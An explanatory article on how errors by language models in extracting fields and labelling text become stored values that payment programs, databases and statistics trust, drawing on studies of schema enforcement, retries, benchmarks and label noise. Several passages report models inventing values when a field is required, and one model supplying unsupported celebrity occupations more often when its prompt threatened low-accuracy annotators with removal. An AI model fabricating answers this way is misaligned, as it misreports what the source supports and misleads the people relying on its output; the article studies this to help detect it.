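# When a model's errors become database entries, labels and rules that other software trusts

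## How a model's output becomes a stored fact

Organisations use artificial intelligence to turn documents, images and conversations into data that ordinary software can process. A model reads an invoice and fills in a row of a payments table, or reads thousands of customer messages and labels each one a complaint or a question. Other programs then act on the row or label, usually without checking the original invoice or message. If the model made a mistake, those programs treat it as they would a correct value.

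Most of these models are language models. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is and builds its output one piece at a time. Many current ones also take images, such as a scanned page. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, whereas a deterministic program, such as a spreadsheet formula, always gives the same one. Many business systems now use a language model to read the input and deterministic software for the steps that follow.

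### One invoice, from page to payment

Suppose a furniture supplier sends a company a paper invoice for €1,480.00, covering two desks at €740.00 each. The scanner leaves a dark mark across the first digit of the total.

The scan is the source, which is the document, image or record the model works from. The company gives the model the scan and a schema, which lists the fields the answer must have and the type of value each may hold. Here the fields are supplier (text), date (a date), total (a number) and currency (a three-letter code). The model misreads the marked 1 as a 7 and returns a total of 7480.00, and the company's system writes that into its payments table. The new row is a structured artifact, meaning a model output stored in a fixed form that programs can read. A label (a category attached to an item, such as "complaint"), a link between two database entries and a rule that a model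 has written are also structured artifacts.

Each night a payment program (the consumer) reads the table and pays any invoice from an approved supplier if the total is under €10,000. This supplier is approved and the recorded total is €7,480, so the program pays the invoice and the company overpays by €6,000. The program has not malfunctioned, and it would make the same decision every time it ran on that row. The total is now a stored error, a wrong value saved in an artifact without any sign that it is doubtful.

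*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sketches a similar system for approving a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. A language model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields, including whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. Fixed code approves the drug if that field is true. The code also sends the case to a human reviewer if the blood-sugar figure falls outside a plausible range. This check catches some absurd figures but not a wrong entry in the diabetes field, because true and false are both plausible values.

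### Why organisations build it this way

A payment program needs a number in a known place, not a paragraph of prose. For decades, people supplied that number by typing it in or by writing pattern-matching rules for each document layout. These rules work poorly when documents vary. On 5,680 invoices, Trooskens and colleagues extracted 20.3% of key fields correctly with pattern-matching alone and 80.0% with a language model. That is a strong reason to use a model for extraction, even though it still got one key field in five wrong.

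Keeping the model out of the later steps makes them cheaper, faster and more repeatable. In another test by the same group, a model wrote a piece of code once, and the code then handled each request alone. After about 17 requests, this was cheaper than calling the model every time. The code answered in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with two seconds for the model, and gave identical results on every run, compared with 95% for the model. An invoice pipeline gets these savings only after the reading step, because the model still has to read each new page.

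Labour is often the larger saving. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a state-owned tourism company that receives 97% of its orders as screenshots of chat messages. In the paper's system, a model extracts the facts of the order and chooses the applicable pricing policy, and a deterministic engine then computes the price. The system handled 3,960 orders over six months. Handling time fell from about ten minutes to under two, and the order team shrank from 15–20 people to three. Those three still had to change the list of items by hand in nearly half of the orders before anyone could quote a price.

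Companies want to cut this remaining human work most of all. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singaporean bank OCBC note that manual checking of extracted fields still accounts for most of the cost per document at most financial institutions. Companies are therefore drawn to straight-through processing, in which software approves an extracted value with little or no human review.

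Developers also claim that running deterministic software after the model improves auditability, the degree to which an outsider can establish how a result was reached and whether it is right. Trooskens and colleagues write that every decision then traces to a specific line of code. Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) add in *Metadata-Driven AI* that once people have validated such code, any error in it is a programming error that someone can find and fix. This does not address what happens when correct code receives wrong input.

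### What storage removes

Anyone holding the furniture invoice could catch the mistake in seconds, because two desks at €740 come to €1,480. But the payments table has no column for the desks, and it doesn't record the other possible reading of the smudged digit. If a clerk had asked the model about the total in conversation, it might have answered that the figure appeared to be €7,480 but that the first digit was hard to read. A number field can hold only the figure. Even if the model had calculated a probability of 0.55 for the 7 and 0.40 for the 1, the stored value would look the same as one with a probability of 0.999.

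A company can store two things that a schema with four fields leaves out. One is an evidence span, the exact passage of the source that supports a value. The other is provenance, the value's history, which covers its source, the model and prompt that produced it, and later changes.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) measured how hedges are lost in a related kind of store, the memory that lets an AI agent carry information from one session to the next. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to condense conversations into short facts. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions that a colleague, Alice, is now an administrator, a status Alice later lost. Both products stored the lower status when the same conversation contained the correction, but when the correction happened elsewhere, they kept a flat statement of the promotion, with nothing to mark it as out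 of date. Although nobody had attacked the system, an agent relying on that memory then wrongly granted 11 of 16 access requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other.

Wording made much of the difference. When Kwon gave five models the false claim as a plain statement, all five wrongly granted 81% of requests. With "probably" added, two granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Storing the original words also helped, though less reliably. In one test, someone planted the false claim and the agent saw a warning that its memory was unverified. Wrong approvals averaged 17% with a store that kept each remark verbatim and about 37% with the two products, but one of the five models did worse with the verbatim store. These scenarios are small and hand-built. Still, a language model can take "probably" into account if the store keeps the word, which a rule that compares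 a number with 10,000 cannot do.

Saving the model's own probability with each value is only a partial safeguard. Goh and Mueller (2026) point out in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* that some suppliers do not release it. Where it is available it can mislead, because a model that faithfully copies the garbled text of a bad scan may assign that text a high probability. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested how well the probability identified errors in invoice fields, about a quarter of which the model had got wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right values from wrong ones, the average probability scored 0.705, while a detector that also used the legibility of the page, the position of the value and a second, differently organised reading scored 0.928. Most of that extra evidence comes from the source,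 so a company that keeps only the row has lost much of what it would need to detect an error.

### Well-formed, faithful, true

Someone who asks whether the payments table is "valid" may be asking any of three questions, and people often mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

A record is well-formed if it obeys the schema, whether or not its values are true. A row whose total reads "about 1,480" fails because the field takes only numbers. Software can check whether a record is well-formed without looking at the invoice. It can also enforce the schema while the model is writing, by blocking any next piece of text that would break it.

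The row with 7480.00 is well-formed but does not match its source. Detecting the mismatch requires comparing the row with the scan.

A stored value can match its source and still be wrong if the source is wrong. If the model had stored 1480.00, exactly as printed, but the supplier had delivered one desk and billed for two, the row would agree with the invoice and the company would still pay €740 too much. Someone would have to count the desks to find the error, because rereading the scan wouldn't reveal it.

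A model's output can fit a schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models texts, questions and schemas, and compared each returned value with a reference, the answer that testers treat as correct. On text, GPT-5.4's output fit the schema 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values matched the reference. GLM-4.7 had the highest match rate, at 83.0%. Some mismatches were differences in wording, such as "United States" where the reference had "American". Others were errors. For example, one model returned "25 to 35" from a meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35. Stronger models have appeared since, and the testers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so 83% is a poor guide to the best score possible now.

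Goh and Mueller give an example similar to the invented invoice. The text records a payment of $1,530.00 for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The output has the right format for both fields, but it gives the total as 1530.50 and the date as 2024-02-31, which does not exist.

Enforcing the schema more strictly does not close this gap, and with small models it can widen it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that hard enforcement produced more valid records but shifted errors into records that were valid and wrong. The usual repair, asking the model again when software cannot parse the output, does not fix those records. The loss of accuracy varies widely by model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a loss of 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. Singh and colleagues found little effect on the three commercial models they checked,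 with results ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.3.

### Errors that repeat, and records that never appear

If the mark on the furniture invoice was a speck of dust, the error is random, and next month's invoice will probably scan correctly. If the supplier's typeface has a 1 with a long upper stroke that the model regularly reads as a 7, the error is systematic and will recur whenever the same kind of input appears. The distinction matters most when someone adds up the rows. Random errors that are as often too high as too low tend to cancel in a total over ten thousand invoices, although the individual payments are still wrong. Reading 1 as 7 always raises the total, and adding more invoices only makes the inflated figure look more reliable.

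An obvious test is to have the model read the page several times and see whether its answers agree. Jin and colleagues tried this with two models and five readings per document. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, agreement scored only 0.54 to 0.73 as a sign of correctness, because many errors were systematic, with the model giving the same wrong value every time.

Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tested two now-outdated models on 2,400 synthetic Spanish bills. Changing the settings that control randomness moved the overall accuracy score of one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, by less than a percentage point. Changing the bill's layout had a much larger effect, as 87% of the values the model extracted were correct on the easiest layout and 78% on the hardest. Both models had trouble with the same fields, including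 the customer-service phone number and the energy rate.

Missing records need a different check from wrong values. If the model had skipped the furniture invoice, the unpaid supplier would presumably have complained, which an overpaid supplier has less reason to do. An auditor who picks rows from the table and compares each with its scan can find wrong totals, but not an invoice that has no row. To find a missing invoice, the auditor has to start from the scans and check that each one has a row.

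Schemas can lead a model to enter a wrong value where it should leave a gap. A prompt that demands a total for every page pushes the model to supply one, even where no total is legible. In one of the electricity-bill tests, the smaller model, Mistral-small, missed none of the values that were present, but about a tenth of the values it returned were wrong. Gómez and Sánchez attribute this to a tendency to fill in fields that the bill did not contain. The alternative is abstention, a recorded refusal to give a value when the evidence is insufficient. Kumar argues that a silently wrong value is more dangerous than a visibly absent one, which is persuasive as long as people can tell that the value is missing.

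Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned logs of industrial shifts into summaries for the incoming crew and a compliance dashboard. Every output was valid JSON, a common text format for named fields, but every one had at least one required section missing or empty. A crew member who found an empty list of events could not tell whether the shift had been quiet or the system had dropped the section. The developers then used ordinary code to copy timestamps and similar facts, and left only the judgments to the model. In a test on 15 synthetic logs, this brought the share of complete summaries to 47%, and all the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. Once the developers had the software add an entry in such cases, stating what it had examined and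 that it had found nothing, every summary was complete.

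## Extracting fields from documents

Companies that want well-formed records usually rely on what suppliers call structured output, which enforces the schema while the model writes. It enforces only the schema, so a record can be well-formed and still be wrong.

### How software enforces a schema

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token *i* is

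*p*(*i*) = e^*z*(*i*) / (sum of e^*z*(*j*) over all tokens *j*)

To enforce a schema, the supplier first converts it into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next at each point. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, quote OpenAI's warning that the first request with a new schema takes longer because of this step. While the model writes, the software looks up the permitted tokens and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity before applying softmax, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Those tokens then have a probability of zero, and the permitted ones share the whole:

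new *p*(*i*) = old *p*(*i*) / (sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens)

Suppose an invoice gives an amount but no currency, and the schema permits only EUR or USD, each of which is one token. Before the masking, the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to tokens that would begin a remark such as "not stated", 0.18 to EUR and 0.12 to USD. The software excludes the tokens that would begin a remark and rescales the rest, which gives 0.18/0.30 = 0.60 for EUR and 0.40 for USD. Depending on the settings, it then takes the more probable code or draws one at random in those proportions. The record will probably read EUR, although most of the model's original probability was on remarks such as "not stated". If the company stores a probability with the value, it may store 0.60 rather than 0.18.

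EUR is one and a half times as probable as USD both before and after the masking, because the grammar contains no information about the invoice. The grammar permits every digit in a number field, so it doesn't help the model decide whether a smudged digit is a 1 or a 7.

Enforcing a schema raises accuracy when a model would otherwise make formatting mistakes. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that every model tested on a set of about 100 short tasks gave more answers that were exactly correct with the schema enforced than without. *Inference for Reasoning Models* shows that this gain is limited in a test of function calls, in which a model names a program to run and supplies its inputs. The Llama and Mistral models in that test already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement did not make their calls more accurate. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement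 raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct ones by only 5.5. If the other calls stayed as they were, about two in three of the newly valid calls were wrong, and software that would have rejected them before now accepts them. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of errors that remain under enforcement, including one in which the model chose a permitted but wrong option from a fixed list.

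Suppliers' schema enforcement can fail entirely on large schemas. Ferguson and colleagues ran six models from 2025 on 35 documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with enforcement switched on. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, largely because every supplier rejected the résumé schema as too complex, a failure that staff can at least see.

### Where errors stop being visible

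*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often a required field leads a model to invent a value when the input can't contain the answer. One input was a social-media post that showed 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not the text of any reply, and Usman asked thirteen models how people had reacted. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When a schema required a sentiment entry, it made one up in all 40 trials, but it never did so when the schema also offered "insufficient evidence" as an option.

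That remedy failed with smaller models. All nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) invented a reaction in at least 60% of trials, even when they could choose "insufficient evidence". Claude Haiku 4.5, given the required field, broke the schema every time and explained in prose why it could not answer. That is honest, but a program that needs JSON will treat it as a crash. Newer models have replaced most of these, and few real forms have a field for something wholly absent from the source, so the percentages are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary work. Still, the results show that developers cannot assume a model that abstains in conversation will also abstain when it fills in a form.

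Closed lists, where the model must pick from fixed options, are especially risky. Usman also gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It chose a mood for the customer on all 20 tickets, such as "frustrated" on a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. In the text field for a customer quotation, it wrote that no quote was available. A closed list lets the model report missing information only if the list's author included an option for it.

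A closed list also forces the model to choose one of the listed values in cases that the list's author did not foresee. Suppose the furniture supplier sends a credit note for €740 after the company returns a desk, and the schema's document type can only be "invoice" or "receipt". If the model picks "invoice", the payment program pays €740 that it should have deducted.

Some developers ask for such guesses. When the model cannot find a required value and the schema has no default, the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, tells it to enter a # sign for text and the first option for a closed list. Anyone reading the table would recognise the # as a placeholder, but the first option looks like any other answer. Minimum list lengths cause similar trouble. *Padding to k* (2026) reports that open-weight models add extra entries to reach the minimum.

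Other errors arise when the model extracts a value without the words that give it meaning. If a chart reads "no history of type 2 diabetes" and the model misses the "no", it sets the diabetes field to true. A voltage of 548 millivolts becomes a thousand times too large if the model stores 548 in a field that other programs read as volts.

A check for impossible dates catches most, but not all, of the errors a model makes when it swaps the day and month. A British supplier writes 3 April as 03/04, while an American one writes 04/03. If a model applies the wrong convention to a year of daily invoices, 221 of the 365 dates have an impossible month, so software can reject them. Another 12, such as 5 May, stay the same. The remaining 132, more than a third of the year, become other real dates and pass the check.

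An empty field is ambiguous too, because the model may have missed a value that the document contains. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold spray (a way of coating surfaces with metal powder), a model left fields out of its records. Many of the articles went back to people for labeling. But where the model had answered "false" to a yes-or-no question and omitted the related details, *HUGO-CS* treats those details as empty. That is reasonable if the "false" is right, but if it is wrong, the empty fields are wrong too.

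Scoring rules can blur the same distinction. *ExtractBench*, by Ferguson and colleagues, separates a field that the model explicitly marks as empty from one that it leaves out. An unrelated benchmark also named *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) counts an omitted field as empty and gives credit if the reference is empty too. A model that skipped the field scores as well as one that searched the page and found nothing.

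A model can also stop before the end of a document. In the same benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on documents of more than fifty. Commercial models often cut long lists short, and a list of holdings that ends halfway can still pass a format check.

In other cases the developers never gave the model the text. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes PERLA, a database that a language model fills from research papers on perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. The model reads a paper's main text but not its figures or supplementary files, so a measurement that appears only in the supplement never reaches the database. Over 106 days the software that looks for new papers found 311 relevant ones but could get open-access copies of only 75. It also rejects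 any paper that mentions terms such as "machine learning" or "molecular dynamics" in the text it screens, because the developers want experiments, not simulations. This also excludes experimental papers that include some simulation, and the database doesn't record that they are missing.

### Retrying until the output fits

PERLA's software runs the model at temperature 0, so the model always picks the most probable token. If an output doesn't fit the schema, the software resends the request with the error message attached, up to three times. Because temperature 0 removes most random variation, any change in the answer on a retry would come mainly from the error message.

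Suppose a paper gives a cell's efficiency as "20 to 21%" and the field takes a single number. If the model returns the range, the software reports a format error saying that the value must be a number. The model can then return 20, 21 or 20.5, which passes the check but loses the range the paper reported.

Suppose that 1,000 papers produce 940 outputs that fit the schema, 47 of them with a wrong efficiency, and 60 that don't fit. Retrying makes all 60 fit, but 12 of these now contain a wrong efficiency. The database gains 48 correct records, which is why developers retry, but the total number of wrong efficiencies rises from 47 to 59. Visible failures drop from 60 to zero, so a developer who watches only the failure count will think the system has become perfect. Storing the number of retries with each record would at least let someone test whether the retried records are less accurate.

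Besides using a schema, Shabih and colleagues' software searches the paper for every number the model extracted and deletes those it cannot find. For an efficiency of 21.3%, it accepts 21.3, 21.30, 0.213 or a rounded 21%. This catches invented numbers, but not a real number that the model took from the wrong place. That gap matters because, in two audits that *Padding to k* cites, most wrongly extracted values were real text from the document.

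A second check uses physics. Under standard light, a cell's efficiency in percent equals its current density (in milliamps per square centimetre) times its voltage times its fill factor (the percentage of its theoretical power that the cell delivers), divided by 100. A cell with a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80% should have an efficiency of 24.0 × 1.10 × 80 / 100 = 21.1%. If the model takes a voltage of 1.15 from another cell in the same paper, the formula gives 22.1%. The software discards any entry whose calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, so it would discard this one.

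The check is useful because papers often describe several cells, and the typical mistake is to mix their numbers. It misses the error if the model takes all four numbers from the wrong cell, because they agree with one another and all appear in the paper, even though the database attributes them to the wrong materials. Shabih and colleagues report that 99.6% of the model's entries satisfy the formula, compared with 82.2% in an older database that people compiled by hand. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, since PERLA's software discards entries that fail the check, and some of the older entries are averages over several cells, for which the formula need not hold.

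To measure accuracy directly, the group compared the model's output with references for 101 cells from 20 papers. Claude Sonnet 4, the model they chose, had a precision (the share of extracted values that match the reference) above 90% in every broad category. Precision varied more between individual fields. It was 96% for current density and 95% for the cell's architecture, but 84% for the concentration of solutions and 79% for the duration of processing steps. These figures are from before the number search and the physics check, so the finished database should be somewhat more accurate. The model is also well over a year old.

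Shabih and colleagues call this human-level precision. Thirteen specialists labelled papers for the project, and all of them agreed in only 13% of cases, so the human standard was not high. They also started from answers that an early version of the pipeline had filled in, which saves time but may have biased them toward the model's readings.

### Scripts that run without warnings

Models also convert data that is already in tables, usually by writing a script. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on Next Steps, a study that has surveyed the same group of young people in England from age 14 to age 32. Answer codes and question wordings differ between rounds, and researchers must reconcile them before they can analyse the data. The models had to write scripts that produced 102 variables, such as income and ethnicity, in 20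 tasks, with three attempts at each. Their results were compared with those of experienced researchers who had already done the same work. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while numerical variables had to match almost exactly.

The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 85.9% of the variables right. Nixon and colleagues then ran six regressions to estimate how much income or body mass index (weight relative to height) differed between two groups of people, divided by sex, ethnicity or whether they had been in paid work at 19. All six results from Gemma's data were identical to those from the reference data. But Gemma had completed the tasks for all five of these variables in every attempt, and none of the regressions used housing tenure, which no model ever completed. The matches are therefore little evidence of how errors in a variable would affect an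 analysis.

Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model to produce usable output, coded some missing answers in the income data as "1", an ordinary value, where the reference had "-1", the code for missing. The estimated income difference between people who had been in paid work at 19 and everyone else was −£38.64 in the reference data, a clear difference, but +£10.60 in Ministral's data, small enough to be due to chance. The estimated income difference between the two ethnic groups rose from £54 to £165. The regressions on body mass index barely changed.

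Ministral's scripts ran without warnings, and the variables looked plausible. Nixon and colleagues found the mistakes by comparing the data with the reference cell by cell. A research team preparing a new survey could not do this, because it would have no reference. Missing answers caused many of the errors for every model. Leaving them out of the comparison raised the share of correct variables from 86.2% to 94.4% for Gemma and from 55.1% to 80.5% for Ministral.

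### From single fields to whole records

Suppliers often quote accuracy per field, but a company that wants to process an invoice without human review needs every field to be right. If each field is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a record with 20 fields is fully correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The chance falls to 61% with 50 fields and 37% with 100.

Errors often occur together. A bad scan can spoil every field on the page, and a misread column heading spoils the whole column. At 99% accuracy per field, 1,000 records with 20 fields each contain 200 wrong values. If each wrong value falls in a different record, 800 records are fully correct. If the wrong values fill every field of ten records, the other 990 are correct. If errors were independent, about 818 records would be correct, which is close to the worst case.

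In tests by Goh and Mueller, how much errors clustered in the same documents varied between tasks. GPT-5 had to find 56 kinds of personal information in short texts, and it got 97.9% of fields right. If its errors had been independent, 30% of documents would have been fully correct. The actual figure was 46%, so the errors clustered. On financial news, with seven fields, independent errors would have left 69% of documents fully correct and the actual figure was 70%, which shows little sign of clustering. A high score per field can also mislead. In the sample document that Goh and Mueller print from the personal-information test, only four of the 56 fields have a value, so a model that returned nothing would get 52 of them right.

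When errors cluster so that every field on a page is wrong, a reviewer will notice after reading any one of them, but finding scattered errors requires someone to read all 20 fields.

The most demanding recent test, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), ran 18 systems on 100 long, difficult business documents generated for the purpose. Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent that can run code and reread pages, extracted 61% of the documents without an error, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra did better on accuracy per value, with an F1 score of 96.3% to Opus 5.5's 93.1%. F1 is twice the number of correct values divided by the sum of the values returned and the values expected. Opus made more errors, but they were concentrated in fewer documents.

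In the benchmark, a single oversight can make many values wrong. One report of shareholdings includes several later amendments, and according to a note on page 2, a certain type of amendment replaces all the earlier tables. A system that misses the last such amendment and copies the original table gets 308 of 3,986 values wrong, even though each of those 308 values appears in the document. In a broadcaster's report, missing one cap on advertising figures makes 21 of the 35 expected values wrong.

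These numbers understate how well current models handle ordinary paperwork. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately kept documents that their trial systems failed on, and they note that many systems now score above 95% on most older benchmarks. On the 370 business documents in the group's July benchmark, the best system scored 95.6% per value and OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6%. The group works for LlamaIndex, which sells the best-scoring system. Smaller models working alone can do much worse. In *Relational Deep Dive* (2025), Chao, Guan and colleagues found errors in up to 30% of rows on difficult datasets before adding any correction.

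### When the reference is wrong

All of these percentages depend on the reference answers. Goh and Mueller examined public benchmarks for structured output and found many wrong or inconsistent references in every one. In a dataset of personal information, a message asks someone to reply before "the examination date, 18/01/1960", and the reference lists that date as a date of birth. In a dataset of financial news, one reference lists "complete" as a job title, though the sentence contains the word "compete" instead.

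Some cases have no clear answer. One lease runs for five years "from January 1, 2009 to December 31, 2014", which is six years, and a registration certificate in the same document gives the end date as December 31, 2013. The reference answer is 2014, so a model that answered 2013 would lose the point, even though 2013 fits both the certificate and the five-year term. In the set of 100 short tasks on which enforcing the schema helped, one reference answer was also faulty. It was just a copy of the schema, and the researchers excluded it.

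Faulty references can distort a score in either direction. Suppose a model gets 98% of values right, 5% of the references are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. Apart from rare coincidences, the model matches the reference only when both are right, so it scores about 0.98 × 0.95 = 93%, and its measured error rate is 7% instead of 2%. A half-point gap between two models, like the one between the leading scores in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, could then come entirely from the references. But if the model makes the same mistake as the reference, the error counts as a correct answer and the score is too high.

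Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which sells software for detecting errors in model output, including the CONSTRUCT scoring method that their paper introduces. This gives them a commercial reason to find fault with existing benchmarks. They give examples of wrong references but don't count how many there are. Readers can check the examples against the quoted text, and most are valid. How much the errors change any particular published score is unknown.

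Shared mistakes are a particular concern when models help write the reference answers. For the real documents in their July benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems and provisionally accepted any result they all agreed on, including that a field was empty. A reviewer settled the disagreements. The group chose systems from different families to make shared errors less likely, and people checked every field on the scanned forms. But if every system misses the same line in a contract, the reference records the field as empty, and a better model that later finds the line will lose a point.

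## Labels in bulk and the statistics computed from them

A company that has a model label 100,000 customer messages will never read most of the labels. It wants a statistic, such as the share of messages that are complaints, or a comparison between two groups of customers. Social scientists use models in the same way to label tweets and news articles, and developers use labels in bulk as rewards when they train other models. Even over so many messages, a few per cent of wrong labels can matter, because the mistakes usually don't cancel out.

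### From two error rates to a wrong percentage

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 messages are complaints. The model has a false negative rate of 10%, so it marks one complaint in ten as something else. It has a false positive rate of 5%, so it marks one in twenty of the other messages as a complaint.

| | Labelled "complaint" | Labelled "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a complaint | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
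| Really something else | 4,500 | 85,500 | 90,000 |
| Total | 13,500 | 86,500 | 100,000 |

In general,

measured share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

which here gives 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135. The company's report shows 13.5% complaints when the truth is 10%, and a third of the messages marked as complaints are something else. Yet the model labelled 94.5% of the messages correctly. The lower of the two error rates does most of the damage, because it applies to nine times as many messages.

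The two kinds of error cancel only when they are equally common. With these rates, that happens when a third of the messages are complaints. If the true share is lower, the share computed from the labels is too high, and if the true share is higher, the computed share is too low.

As with the misread invoice totals, a larger dataset doesn't help. The usual 95% confidence interval for a measured share *p* is *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* and *n* is the number of messages. For 13.5% of 100,000 messages, the standard error is 0.11 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 13.3% to 13.7% and excludes the true 10%. The formula accounts for chance in which messages arrived, but not for wrong labels.

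Labeling errors distort counts most when the category is rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a search through police crash reports for cases involving a pregnant person, which make up about one report in a thousand. At the error rates above, a model reading 100,000 such reports would find 90 of the 100 real cases and add 4,995 false ones. The study's labels were far more accurate, but it still applied its correction for errors only to reports that an earlier step had selected, where real cases were common.

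Distortions of this size occur in practice. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model read 2,977 UK police incident logs and marked 12.8% as containing evidence of substance misuse. An adjustment based on human review lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. The way the researchers combined labels may have added to the overestimate. They split long logs into segments and gave each log the highest rating of any segment, so one false positive was enough to mark the whole log. If the false positive rate is 5% per segment and errors are independent, a log with four segments and no real evidence has a 19% chance of being wrongly marked.

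False positives also distort test scores when a model's labels serve as the reference. Suppose a hospital has a language model label patients as diseased or healthy, then uses those labels to test a program that reads scans. The program's true detection rate is 95%, and it wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If the labels have the same error rates as the complaint labels, and 10% of patients are ill, then 4,500 of every 13,500 patients labelled diseased are healthy. If the program's errors are unrelated to those in the labels, its measured detection rate is (9,000 × 0.95 + 4,500 × 0.05) / 13,500, or 65%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examined this kind of case at the same disease rate. Cutting the labeller's false positive rate from 10% to zero reduced the uncertainty in the measured detection rate by up to 24%, while the same cut in the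 false negative rate reduced it by up to 6%.

### False differences between groups

Suppose the company also has messages from a second country, where customers write more bluntly. Again 10% are complaints and the model misses one in ten of them, but it mistakes 10% of the other messages for complaints. The measured share is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%. A manager who sees 18% against 13.5% concludes that service is worse in the second country, although the true share is 10% in both. With 50,000 messages from each country, the gap is about 20 times its standard error, so it will be statistically significant on any ordinary test.

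If the error rates are the same in both groups, labeling errors shrink a real difference between the groups but cannot create one. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate), which is 0.85 for the first country's rates. True shares of 10% and 20% would appear as 13.5% and 22%, a gap of 8.5 points instead of 10.

Error rates can differ between groups for reasons that a model's overall accuracy does not reveal. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three models to label a person's occupation, age bracket and country from a short text alone, and to answer "cannot determine" if the text gave no clue. Some of the texts used the names of 995 famous people, and others used invented names. One text said that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden, and GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment.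 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17% of the texts about famous people, but never supplied an occupation for an invented name. Almost all of the details it supplied were true of the celebrity, so they would pass a check against an encyclopedia even though nothing in the text supports them.

The rate was 26.5% for musicians and 13.9% for people in film and television. Anyone who used these labels to study how often texts mention a person's job would find a difference between the two groups that came from the model. The overall rate rose to 25.7% when Wang and Song added a warning to the prompt that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, and it fell to zero when they replaced the names with a placeholder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained correctly on all three attributes, so this is a fault of one model, not of current models in general.

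Different models can also err in opposite directions on the same subject. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three small open-weight models. Zephyr failed to mark 73% of offensive tweets, while Mistral wrongly marked 60% of harmless tweets as hate speech. On tweets about abortion, all three overused the neutral label and understated the share opposing abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points. These models are old and weak, but their errors show why a researcher cannot guess the direction of the error in advance.

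### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a researcher would reach a different conclusion by using model labels instead of human ones. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social-science work and had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts for each task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One such hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

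For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression with the human reference labels and with the model's labels, and checked whether each showed a statistically significant difference. A difference counted as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time when the groups were really alike. GPT-4o did best, but its labels showed a significant difference 26% of the time when the reference labels showed none. When the reference labels did show one, its labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction another 4% of the time.

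In the study, labels from the strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. This figure is the average of the error rates in those two situations, so it would differ in a field where most of the tested differences are real, or where few are. For the smallest models it was 50%, close to the 53% from random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 40% on average.

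Error rates depended heavily on effect size and were highest when the reference result was close to the threshold for significance. For hypotheses that narrowly missed the threshold, the risk of a false finding approached 70%. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since a small change in any dataset can push a borderline result across the threshold. But some errors also occurred far from it, so a strong result from model labels is more reliable than a borderline one but can still be wrong.

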